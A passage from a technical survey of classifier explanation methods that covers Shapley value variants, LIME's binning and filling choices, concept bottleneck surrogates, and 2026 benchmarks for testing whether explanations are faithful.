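Chen and colleagues argue that each version suits a different purpose. Their example for the interventional version is a person who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. Using records from a lending site, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average value, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear and the test changed one feature without changing the others,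 which is what the interventional values measure. In practice, features may change together, since an applicant who earns more will probably also borrow less.

Their example for the observational version comes from biology, where the aim is to learn about the disease more than the model. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing the values for 40 of the genes and adding noise. Then they trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes that the model had left out. But the researchers got similar results from the interventional ranking by switching to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This took seconds, whereas preparing the observational values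 took six hours.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists researchers on both sides of the dispute, with Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommending the interventional version for almost every use, and Aas, Jullum and Løland preferring the observational one for risk management. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) mentions another option, assigning credit along the edges of a graph that shows how the features cause one another, but this requires knowing the graph.

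The interventional version is better for explaining a classifier faithfully, because it gives an unused feature a score of zero. The observational version suits other questions, such as whether a model that never receives a person's ethnicity still tracks it through other features. The two versions agree when the features are independent of one another, so Chen and colleagues would start by looking for such features. Named parts of animals are poor candidates because ears, muzzles and tails occur together.

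Correlation can also hide a feature that the model does use. Canizales and colleagues found signs that image encoders still infer a concept from its surroundings after its pixels are erased. Their top explanations for "deer" included "hunting", "wildlife" and the pair "rack" (of antlers) and "forest". If a picture shows a forest and the body of a deer, an encoder may represent antlers whether or not they are visible. Painting them out then barely changes the score, and the reader wrongly concludes that antlers don't matter. Erasing one of several interchangeable parts also lowers the score only slightly, but in that case the classifier relies on another cue instead of inferring the erased part.

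### Where one feature ends and the next begins

A segmentation that cuts an ear into three gives each piece a much smaller weight than the whole ear should get. The same problem is easier to study in tables of numbers. To explain a decision about one loan applicant, LIME divides each numerical column into bins and uses features such as "debt between €8,000 and €12,000". Each feature is 1 for anyone in the applicant's bin and 0 for everyone else.

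The default is to put a quarter of the data into each bin. Sokol and Flach call such bins distribution-aware, because they depend only on how the data are distributed. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone who owes more than €10,000, and the bins end at €4,000, €8,000 and €12,000. An applicant who owes €11,000 shares a bin with people whom the model accepts. If debts are spread evenly within that bin, the model refuses half of the people in it and a third of the people outside it. The feature therefore seems to raise the chance of refusal by only 17 percentage points, even though the model's decision depends on debt alone.

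Sokol and Flach prefer class-aware bins, whose edges follow the model's own outputs. With an edge at €10,000, the model refuses everyone on one side and nobody on the other, and the effect of the feature is 100 points. To find such edges automatically, they fit a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data where the split best separates the classes. They measure the result by its impurity,

$$\sum_{c} p_c\,(1 - p_c),$$

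where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ in a bin. The applicant's original bin scores 0.5, and a bin in which the model treats everyone alike scores 0.

On four small public datasets (wine, breast cancer, house prices and diabetes), trees produced bins as pure as quartile bins, with far fewer of them. For house prices, where the measure was the spread of the values, the tree did better with 80 or more boxes than the quartiles did with 441. The comparison shows that trees can follow a boundary efficiently, which was the point at issue. The result is less impressive than it sounds, though, because decision trees minimise the quantity that the test measured, and Sokol and Flach used the true labels instead of predictions from a black-box model.

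Better edges do not repair the weights of a linear surrogate. Take two features, and let $n_{11}$ be the number of sampled points that match the applicant on both, $n_{10}$ the number that match only on the first and $n_{01}$ the number that match only on the second. Write $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$ for the model's average output over the points that match on the first and on the second feature. Without a constant term, the least-squares weights satisfy

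$$\beta_1 + \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}}\,\beta_2 = \bar y_1, \qquad \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{01}}\,\beta_1 + \beta_2 = \bar y_2.$$

The weights depend on how many sampled points are of each kind, as well as on the model's outputs. Suppose a model approves a loan only if income and savings both match the applicant's bins. If 100 points match on both, 100 on income alone and 100 on savings alone, each feature gets a weight of 0.33, which is fair. If 300 points match on income alone instead, the weights become 0.14 for income and 0.43 for savings, although the model has not changed. Adding a constant term reduces this effect. With the constant and another 100 points that match on neither feature, the same change in the sample moves the weights from 0.50 each to 0.40 for income and 0.60 for savings.

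Sokol and Flach point out that someone could use this to manipulate an explanation by choosing where to sample. They also show that only the edges of the applicant's own bin matter, because every other bin in the column is coded as 0. This groups people who owe far less than the applicant with people who owe far more, even if the model treats them in opposite ways. They advise dropping the linear formula for tables and reading the explanation from the decision tree itself. Uneven counts are less of a problem for LIME's image explanations, because its coin flips produce all combinations of superpixels about equally often.

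### Choosing the examples and the concepts

When a feature is a word, the pictures that illustrate it help define it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of pictures affects explanations from several older methods, including TCAV. They explained the same classifier of indoor and outdoor scenes twice, once with labelled pictures from ADE20k and once with labelled pictures from Pascal.

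The explanations had little in common. For "hockey arena", the top concepts included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. Using Pascal also added dog to the explanation for "corn field". Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's, so this probably has more to do with the collection than with the classifier. TCAV's directions for the same 32 concepts had an average similarity of only 0.078 between the two collections, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Yet in both collections the directions separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it reasonably well, so two directions can both seem to represent "box" and be almost unrelated.

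Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example pictures that resemble the classifier's training data. Few collections have concept labels, so there is often little choice. Starting from a phrase, as Hide and Seek does, has the same problem, because the encoder also learned the phrase from some collection of pictures.

The researchers also asked whether a classifier could plausibly have used the concepts in its explanations. They trained simple linear detectors for each concept on the features of an image network, and compared their accuracy with that of the scene classifier. The median score, out of 100%, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than every concept in its explanation: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). A network that recognises bathrooms more easily than bathtubs seems unlikely to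 use bathtubs to recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

That rule may be too strict. Several unreliable cues can add up to a reliable decision, so a network could recognise bathrooms from faint evidence of five fixtures without detecting any one of them well. The detectors were also linear and trained on a different set of pictures. Still, the low figures are good reason for suspicion, because the explanations came from correlations between the classifier's outputs and human labels, and no one had tested whether removing a bathtub, for example, from a picture changed those outputs.

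A longer list would cover more of what a classifier uses, but people can handle only so many concepts. In an online study with 125 participants, people looked for the listed concepts in a picture and then guessed which of four scenes the classifier had chosen:

| Explanation | Concepts found, of those present | Time per picture | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
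| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures only | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The paper sets a limit of 32 concepts, mainly because 82% of participants preferred a list of 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% wanted 64. The table shows no sudden drop at 32. People found fewer of the concepts as the list grew, but their guesses were about equally good at every length and barely better than with no concepts.

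### Reporting the unexplained share

The simplest remedy for an incomplete feature set is to report how much it leaves out. In the toy case, the auto-encoder method has already computed the 0.8 for the remainder. It could print "ear outline 0.2, everything else 0.8" without extra computation, and readers would then know not to rely on the explanation.

For global explanations, *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) fits a linear formula that predicts a classifier's decisions from human labels for objects and parts, and reports how often the formula is right. For a model that distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes, six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) predicted 95.7% of the decisions. When the same model sorted scenes into 16 categories, a formula with 29 attributes predicted only 46.2%. This was well short of the 78.0% that a linear formula reached on these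 pictures with access to all of the network's own features.

The formula's performance also varied widely between classes, which the average doesn't show. It recovered 99.0% of the model's decisions for homes and hotels, but none for seven of the sixteen categories, including "industrial and construction". Someone asking why the model gave a picture that label would have received a list of attributes that never predicted it.

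This part of *ELUDE* needs only the classifier's decisions and a set of images with concept labels, so it can be run by querying the classifier. A low share of correctly predicted decisions proves that the formula is inadequate, but a high share proves only that it predicts well. Six attributes can predict 95.7% of a model's decisions without the model using any of them, as long as they correlate with the features it does use.

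Some ways of calculating the share guarantee a high figure, whatever the list has missed. Akash and colleagues give each named concept a percentage of the activations that the whole list rebuilds, so the percentages always add up to 100. In the toy case, if the list contained only "ear outline", that concept would get 100%. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tested a related shortcut in a model whose internal state is the sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder, by leaving out the remainder. Concepts then accounted for 100% of the state by definition, but the model did markedly worse on a test of common-sense sentence completion, scoring about 0.31 instead of 0.36, and its developers kept the remainder.

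### Fitting the features to the model

Another remedy is to let the model's outputs shape the features, as class-aware bins do and as FACE does for images. Akash and colleagues' language-anchored decomposition instead fixes its named concepts in advance. On the deletion test, which removes the top concepts from the activations, FACE did slightly better than this decomposition on ImageNet and led by about the same margin on pictures of scenes (0.92 to 0.88). Akash and colleagues attribute the difference to FACE being able to use any direction that affects the decision, including ones that nobody could name.

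Using named concepts does not always reduce accuracy. On photographs of the retina, the named concepts scored 0.95 and FACE scored 0.86, probably because signs of disease appear in small, distinct spots that doctors already have words for, according to the researchers. Longer lists also helped. On ImageNet, the score rose from 0.86 with 10 concepts to 0.90 with 25 and 0.95 with 50, and hardly changed after that. However, most participants in the online study wanted to read fewer than 50 concepts.

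The larger drawback is that the features now depend on the model. Bins with an edge at €10,000 suit the bank's present model, but if the next model has its threshold at €15,000, the old bins will misdescribe it. New bins would fix that, but the two models' explanations would then use different features and be harder to compare.

### Named and unnamed parts

*ELUDE* goes on to describe the part of the classifier that its attributes miss. After fitting the formula for the named attributes, Ramaswamy and colleagues keep it fixed and add a second formula based on the network's internal features $\varphi(x)$:

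$$\text{prediction} = W^\top a(x) + (U^\top V)^\top \varphi(x).$$

Here $a(x)$ lists the named attributes in the picture, and the product $U^\top V$ can use only a few directions in the network. The method fits the attribute part first because, if it fitted both parts at once, the product could copy the classifier's last layer, leaving nothing for the named attributes to explain.

For the 16 scene categories, eight unnamed directions raised the share of predicted decisions from 46.2% to over 75%, close to the ceiling. Researchers can look at the pictures that activate each direction most strongly to find names missing from the list. One direction responded to castle-like buildings, so someone could add "castle" to the list and run the method again.

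The same analysis of a concept bottleneck model for birds was less reassuring. Although such models are built to be interpretable, human labels for 112 attributes predicted only 29.4% of the model's decisions, compared with 26.6% for an ordinary network. Eight unnamed directions raised the bottleneck model's figure above 80%. This may be because its internal attribute scores contain information beyond the attributes they are named for, as the nose score did in the sheep model.

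Fitting the named part first can hide missing cues. In the toy case, if the list contains "ear outline" but not the fur, and the two always occur together, the first formula gives the outline the full 1.0. This leaves nothing for the unnamed part to explain, so the explanation looks complete. *ELUDE* therefore finds missing cues only to the extent that they vary independently of the named ones. Its second formula also needs access to the network's internals. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against citing a small number of unnamed directions as proof that a model is interpretable enough.

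Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the unnamed part into the classifier itself, where it causes another difficulty. People can correct a bottleneck model by changing a named concept, but the unnamed variables usually stay as they were. If someone tells the toy classifier that the ears are the wrong shape for a fox, the fur still contributes 0.8. Marcou and colleagues therefore learn how the named concepts $c$ and the unnamed variables $r$ vary together, and let a correction shift the expected value of $r$:

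$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(c - \mu_c).$$

Here $\mu$ stands for the averages and $\Sigma$ for the covariances. This approach improved predictions on several tasks with incomplete concept lists, and corrections remained effective. As an explanation, however, it again assigns credit observationally, because changing the shape now also changes the fur, so the effect of shape includes the effect of fur.

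## When removal or a stand-in model distorts the result

An explanation can use the right features and still give them the wrong importance values. Most query-only methods either hide part of the input and record the change in the classifier's score, or fit a surrogate model and read off its weights. Both introduce measurement errors, as do many of the tests researchers use to compare explanation methods.

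### Painting over a husky

Sokol and Flach took a picture that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% confidence, and painted over every segment but one. The confidence fell to 9% when they used black, but only to 77% when they used each segment's average colour, the default in LIME's software.

The average colour hides so little because a patch of fur or blurred background is already nearly uniform. The segmentation algorithm also tends to draw boundaries along object edges, so neighbouring patches get different colours and the dog's outline stays visible. The classifier still recognises the husky in the resulting coarse mosaic.

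LIME would still record the 77% as the score of a picture with almost every segment absent. If the segments contributed independently, the weights of the hidden ones would add up to 0.74 with black but only 0.06 with the average colour. From the average-colour weights, a reader would conclude that hardly anything in the picture mattered.

Sokol and Flach tested how general the problem is by cutting 100 ImageNet pictures into between 5 and 40 segments and hiding more and more of them, with 20 random patterns for each number of hidden segments. They compared eight ways of colouring the hidden segments: the average colour, six fixed colours, and a random colour for each segment. The average colour changed the classifier's top score less than the others did, and the gap widened as the segments got smaller. The other seven had similar effects at every segment size.

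Replacing a segment with its average colour tends to change the image less when the segment is smaller, and changes nothing when the segment is a single pixel. This may be another reason for LIME's very low figures in the Naples group's region-flipping tests, if the group used this default colouring with several hundred segments.

Sokol and Flach advise against filling removed regions with the average colour, but their experiment doesn't show that black gives accurate results. They measured the squared change in the score, which combines the effect of losing information with any disruption caused by the fill itself. A fill that turned every picture into nonsense would therefore score very well. Some of the fall from 83% to 9% may come from the black patches themselves, since Jain and colleagues found that such patches made ResNet-50 predict classes like "crossword puzzle".

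### What each kind of removal leaves and adds

| Removal | What it can leave behind | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| The region's own average colour | Colour, and edges between regions | Very little |
| Black, white or another fixed colour | The outline of the region | A flat patch that may itself count as evidence |
| Blur | Average colour and coarse shapes | Colour from just outside the region |
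| Opposite hue | Texture, edges and brightness | Unnatural colours |
| Inpainting | Shadows, reflections and surroundings | Invented content |
| Regenerating the picture | Traces of the feature in other parts of the code | Changes elsewhere in the picture |

A fixed fill colour is neutral only if it doesn't affect the classifier's output. For the husky classifier that relied on snow, a white patch at the bottom of the picture might add the cue it was meant to remove.

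The outline of a removed feature can also reveal what the feature was. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed pixels leaks information and strongly affects the results of removal-based tests. A blacked-out area in the shape of a macaw still shows where the macaw was and how it was sitting. Accurate outlines, such as those from SAM, make this problem worse, while the square patches in Hide and Seek reveal less about the shape.

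Inpainting avoids leaving a hole but adds new content to the image. In OCCAM's macaw example, removing the eye raised the classifier's confidence from 45% to 56%, giving the eye a relevance score of −0.11. The eye may have counted against "macaw", but the inpainting could also have contributed to the increase. LaMa fills a gap to match its surroundings, in this case the macaw's face. If it painted in more plumage, it may have added a cue on which the classifier relied heavily, and the score would then partly reflect the inpainting.

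Regeneration can produce the most natural pictures, but it gives the least control over what stays the same. A generator that removes a hat may also change the hair and lighting. The classifier's score then reflects all these changes, even though only the hat appears in the explanation.

Tokas and colleagues use SigLIP to select from seven fillings, but the selected filling may still distort the classifier's output. Three of the seven are black or nearly black, including both noise fillings, which draw brightness values around zero on a scale from 0 to 255 and set negative values to zero.

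Using different fillings also makes concepts harder to compare. Suppose a black patch lowers a classifier's score by 0.10 whatever it covers, while losing the concept "hat" lowers it by 0.05 and losing "blond hair" lowers it by 0.12. Blacking out the hat then lowers the score by 0.15, and changing the hue of the hair lowers it by 0.12, so the hat ranks first only because of the black patch. Blacking out an unimportant region of the same size would reveal the extra 0.10.

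### Imitating a classifier with a concept bottleneck

A surrogate model can avoid removal by imitating the black box on unedited pictures. In the methods Tokas and colleagues used for comparison, the surrogate is a post-hoc concept bottleneck.

1. Send a large collection of pictures to the black box and record its answers.
2. Run the same pictures through a different network whose internals are available, such as CLIP's image encoder. This gives a vector $a(x)$ for each picture.
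3. Find a direction $c_i$ in that network for each concept, either from example pictures, as in TCAV, or from a text encoder.
4. Score each picture for each concept:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{a(x) \cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}.$$

5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the black box's answers from these scores, with a penalty that keeps most weights at or near zero. Read the weights as a global explanation.

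Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) introduced the technique in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* for another purpose. They took the vectors from the network they wanted to make interpretable and fitted the formula to the correct labels, producing a new classifier meant to replace the old one. According to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the appeal of such a classifier is that its prediction depends on the input only through the concept scores. When the bottleneck serves as a surrogate, this guarantee applies only to the surrogate.

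A surrogate can agree with the black box while using a different concept. Suppose a black box predicts "wolf" whenever it detects snow, and the collection has 100 wolves, 95 of them in snow, and 100 other animals, 5 of them in snow. A surrogate that predicts "wolf" whenever it detects a wolf's muzzle agrees with the black box on 190 of the 200 pictures, or 95%. If CLIP's score for snow is wrong on a tenth of the pictures, a surrogate based on snow agrees on only 90%. The muzzle surrogate would then fit better, and the explanation would hide the black box's reliance on snow. Only the ten pictures that show a wolf without snow or another animal in snow could expose the error, because the muzzle surrogate and the black box agree on all the others.

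Similar accuracy is even weaker evidence that a bottleneck agrees with the original network. For bird species, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report an accuracy of 61.2% for the original network and 58.8% for its bottleneck. Two classifiers with these accuracies could give the same answer on as few as 20% of the pictures. Anyone who uses a bottleneck as a surrogate should therefore report how often it agrees with the black box, preferably on new pictures that break up the usual combinations of concepts.

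### Bottlenecks that work with meaningless concepts

The concept scores may also carry information unrelated to the concepts' names. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced sensible concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" in one test and with terms from Roman law in another. Linear bottlenecks were still more than 85% accurate with either list on ImageNet100, which has 100 classes.

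The reason is simple algebra. If a matrix $W_c$ turns the picture's vector into concept scores and a matrix $W_f$ turns those scores into class scores, the whole calculation is

$$W_f W_c\, a(x) = W a(x).$$

This is just a linear classifier on the original vector. If there are enough concepts to preserve the useful information in $a(x)$, the second matrix can recover it, whatever the concepts are called.

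Tapli and colleagues insert a non-linear layer into the part that computes the concept scores. The choice of concepts then matters, because accuracy on ImageNet100 falls by about 25 percentage points with the irrelevant list. But the bottleneck reaches over 80% with sensible concepts, so it must still classify more than half of the pictures correctly with irrelevant ones, compared with 1% for guessing.

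They also trained the bottleneck to match the outputs of a more accurate linear classifier built on the same image vectors. This raised the bottleneck's accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%, compared with 91.30% for the classifier it imitated. The researchers say someone still needs to check whether such distilled bottlenecks leak information past their concepts. They did not test imitating an outside black box, but the algebra is the same whether the formula is fitted to correct labels or to another model's outputs.

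Researchers can spot an unsuitable concept list before training. Tapli and colleagues take the 100 concepts that best match a picture and use entropy to measure how evenly the match is spread over them. Unsuitable lists scored closer to the maximum of about 4.61, which represents a perfectly even spread. On ImageNet100, sensible concepts scored 3.66, Roman law concepts 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The gap was much smaller on bird pictures, where sensible concepts scored 4.31 and Roman law concepts 4.49. The measure shows whether a list suits the pictures, but not whether the black box uses the concepts on it.

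Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used artificial pictures to check the concept scores. Each picture shows one object with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. The researchers trained bottlenecks in several ways and classified the pictures twice, once with the learned formula and once with the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes. If each score measures the concept it is named after, the correct rule should work.

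| Source of the concept scores | Accuracy with the learned formula | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on the same kind of picture | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, a quarter of them flipped at random | 100% | 98% |
| Correct labels on visually different pictures | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100% | 4% |

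Guessing would get about 3%, so the labels from Grounding DINO were almost useless for the correct rule, even though the learned formula classified every picture correctly. Random mistakes in the labels did little harm because they cancel out in training, unlike systematic mistakes such as reporting a boat wherever there is water. Grounding DINO probably did so badly because it learned from natural photographs and often failed to detect properties of geometric shapes on a white background. It would likely do better on photographs, but researchers seldom have the correct concept labels for photographs that they would need to check this.

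### Does the same worry apply to LIME?

LIME also fits a linear surrogate, and Sokol and Flach object that its weights can mislead when the classifier's response is not linear or the features depend on one another, as neighbouring segments do. Take the earlier example of a car classifier that gives 0.9 if the tyres or the windscreen are visible and 0.1 if neither is. If LIME counts the four possible variants equally, it fits

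$$0.3 + 0.4\,t + 0.4\,w,$$

where $t$ and $w$ are 1 when the tyres and the windscreen are visible. For the complete picture, this predicts a score of 1.1, which is impossible for a probability.

There is a good defense of LIME, at least for pictures, because its coin flips make the segments vary independently. LIME can therefore test a wolf without snow and snow without a wolf, provided they are in separate segments. A bottleneck fitted to unedited pictures includes such cases only if they occur in the data. The weight of 0.4 is also correct as an average and equals each part's Shapley value, but the formula doesn't show that either part alone is enough.

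Another option is to use a more flexible surrogate. QLIME, one of the variants listed in *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026), fits a quadratic formula. Including a term for the combination of both parts gives $0.1 + 0.8\,t + 0.8\,w - 0.8\,tw$, which fits the car example exactly. A decision tree can also represent the combination.

However, a better surrogate can't correct faulty removal. With average-colour filling, a surrogate could predict all of the classifier's scores for the painted-over huskies and still give the dog little weight. Its good fit would only show that it captures how the classifier responds to mosaics of huskies.

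*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that a surrogate used to test an explanation should be simple, have no trainable parts of its own, and use the importance that the explanation assigns to each concept. Otherwise, the surrogate may compensate for a bad explanation.

### Tests that favour their own way of removing things

Region flipping favors methods that fill removed regions the same way it does. Suppose a method blacks out each region in turn and ranks the regions by how much the score falls. If the test also blacks out regions, this method is certain to produce the largest possible fall at the first step, because it chose its first region that way. This is not guaranteed if the test blurs regions instead.

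Rong and colleagues note that different evaluation strategies rank explanation methods inconsistently. Some strategies retrain the classifier on damaged pictures so that its training covers such damage, but this takes a lot of computation and tests a different classifier. Their own procedure corrects for information leaked by the shape of the removed region without retraining, and saves up to 99% of the computation.

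Masking isolated pixels can also lower the score by making the image look unnatural, so a method whose top pixels are scattered across the image may seem better than one whose top pixels form a compact region. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds a random-noise case to a comparison of real explanation methods to separate this effect from the loss of the information in the removed pixels.

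*MambaLIFT* (2026) takes two precautions against this. It compares removing the most relevant pixels first with removing the least relevant first, so that some of the general damage from removing pixels cancels out. It also repeats the test on the same 1,000 pictures with the same explanations, using blur instead of the average colour.

### Hide and Seek's reference scores

Tokas and colleagues recognise that Hide and Seek's reference scores may favour the method over TCAV and the bottlenecks, because they come from masking much like its own. They respond with the experiment that planted a coloured block in a growing share of the training pictures. Hide and Seek's scores fell as they should, but the three bottlenecks gave erratic results. With CLIP, for example, the correlation was 0.71 on CelebA and −0.62 on COCO-Stuff.

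The text and the table describe the experiment differently. In the text, the correlations are between relevance and each classifier's accuracy on clean pictures, across four shares of marked pictures. In the table, they are between relevance and the gap in accuracy between clean and marked pictures, across eleven shares. The reported significance levels are consistent with eleven shares. The choice between accuracy and gap probably matters little, because both fall as the classifier comes to depend on the block.

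A larger weakness is that the coloured block was not one of the concepts scored. The experiment shows that Hide and Seek assigns less relevance to hair and hats when the classifier uses them less, but not that it would identify the block. Any method that measures how strongly a classifier reacts to changes in the real content of a picture might pass this test. The planted-block experiment is still the better evidence of the two, because the researchers controlled the classifier's reliance through its training data instead of measuring it by masking.

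### Missing controls in OCCAM

The largest drops in class score with OCCAM average more than 90%, but removing any large part of a picture can lower the score. Russo and colleagues excluded only masks that covered at least 99% of the picture, so a mask covering 98% still counted as a concept. The comparison with CE-FAM used the same kind of removal for both methods, but the measures used do not adjust for the area removed.

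The obvious control is to remove a random region of the same size and shape from the same picture with the same inpainting model. In the macaw picture, removing the feathers lowered the score by 0.31. If random regions of equal area lowered it by 0.03 on average, the feathers would account for most of the fall. If they lowered it by 0.28, the result would be little evidence that the feathers matter. This control is hard to use when the object fills most of the picture, because a random region of equal size will overlap the object.

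Comparing against random regions would also correct for bias in how the falls are summarised. Since rises count as zero, a concept whose removal moves the score up or down by 10% at random gets an average fall of 5%, although its average effect is zero. Taking the largest fall in each picture increases this bias. With eight such concepts, at least one will almost certainly show a fall of 10%, so a method that lists more concepts has an advantage.

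In place of such a control, Russo and colleagues report the Fréchet Inception Distance between the original and the edited pictures. It was 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S, and they conclude that visual artefacts did not cause the falls. The distance compares two collections by the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of their features in an Inception network:

$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

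A low value means that the edited collection as a whole looks much like the original, but individual edited pictures may not resemble their originals. If we shuffled the collection so that a different picture replaced each one, the distance would be exactly zero, yet most of the classifier's answers would change. The Inception network may also be insensitive to artefacts that affect the classifier under test. The low distance makes gross damage unlikely, but it can't show that traces of the edit had no effect on the classifier.

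### Benchmarks for plausibility and for concept detectors

Two other evaluation schemes from 2026 avoid these problems by measuring something different. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) asked people to compare explanations from pairs of concept bottlenecks, and collected 2,700 judgements on 900 comparisons. All three judges agreed on only 283 comparisons. A panel of five AI models then scored the explanations separately, and its scores matched 70.7% of the clear human preferences, where chance would give 50%. The benchmark uses this panel to rank new bottlenecks. The scores reflect how useful an explanation seems next to the picture, so an explanation that cites a wolf's muzzle could beat one that cites snow, even if the classifier relied on the snow.

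ConceptSMILE, which Mollapour and colleagues published in July 2026, tests the programs that detect concepts. They applied it to two detectors, MedSAM (a version of SAM for medical images) and Qwen2.5-VL, using photographs of the retina. The concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc.

The procedure follows LIME's steps, but it records the change in each concept's score instead of a class score. Its surrogate is XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, instead of a linear formula. Five measures follow:

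- **Attribution accuracy** is how well the important regions match the regions that are clinically relevant.
- **Fidelity** is how well the surrogate predicts the changes in the concept's score.
- **Faithfulness** is the correlation between how much of a concept's region the mask affects and how far the concept's score moves.
- **Stability** is how much of the explanation stays the same after someone adds a date or a logo to the picture.
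- **Consistency** is how little the explanation varies when the procedure runs again on the same picture.

For MedSAM, the surrogate explained 85.0% of the variation in the concept scores, or 84.7% when closer variants were given more weight. MedSAM was also better than Qwen2.5-VL at locating the concepts, while Qwen2.5-VL did better on faithfulness for blood vessels and was more stable with some of the added marks. The 85% measures the surrogate's fit, and it is most informative for variants held out of training, because a flexible surrogate can partly memorise the variants it was trained on.

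The audit does not involve a disease classifier, so it cannot show whether one relies on blood vessels. It could still be useful as a preliminary check for methods like OCCAM, before anyone queries the classifier. If adding a logo changes a detector's score for "vessel", an explanation that uses this detector is unreliable.

### Tests with a known answer

A fair test needs a classifier whose reasons are known without relying on the explanation method or anything similar to it. A planted cue can provide this:

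1. Train one classifier on pictures where the cue appears in only one class, and another on pictures where it appears equally often in every class.
2. Add the cue to new pictures and confirm that only the first classifier's answers follow it.
3. Include the cue in the feature set, along with controls that should not matter, such as nonsense words or random regions of equal area.
4. Explain both classifiers on the same pictures, with at least two kinds of removal.
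5. Check that the cue ranks near the top for the first classifier and no higher than the controls for the second.

The 2026 experiments come close to this. Schnake and colleagues stamped marks on handwritten 6s and specified where the marks were, while Tokas and colleagues varied the share of marked pictures but left the mark off the list. Even a complete version would be limited, because a coloured block is easy to outline and remove, and a method that finds it might still miss a cue such as the texture of fur.

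Artificial data can cover several cues at once. In the pictures that Schmalwasser and colleagues used, the class depends on shape, colour and texture together, so a classifier that gets every combination right must use all three. An explanation of such a classifier that leaves out texture is wrong. With less accurate classifiers, knowing what determines the correct label doesn't tell us which cues the classifier uses.

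For text, people can write the changed inputs themselves. CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews from 2022, pairs reviews with versions in which someone has changed what the review says about the food, the service, the noise or the ambience. If $x$ is the original review, $x'$ the edited one and $\hat{e}$ the effect that the explanation predicts for the edit, the error is

$$\big|\,(f(x') - f(x)) - \hat{e}\,\big|.$$

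Suppose a writer edits a review to describe fast service instead of slow service, and the classifier's score for "positive" rises from 0.5 to 0.8. An explanation that predicts a rise of 0.3 is right for this edit, and one that predicts 0.1 is off by 0.2. This test only requires querying the classifier, and both versions of the review are ordinary text, with no gap or filler that could affect the score. The test is less accurate if writers also change other things, and they may make the review more cheerful or better written when they change the service.
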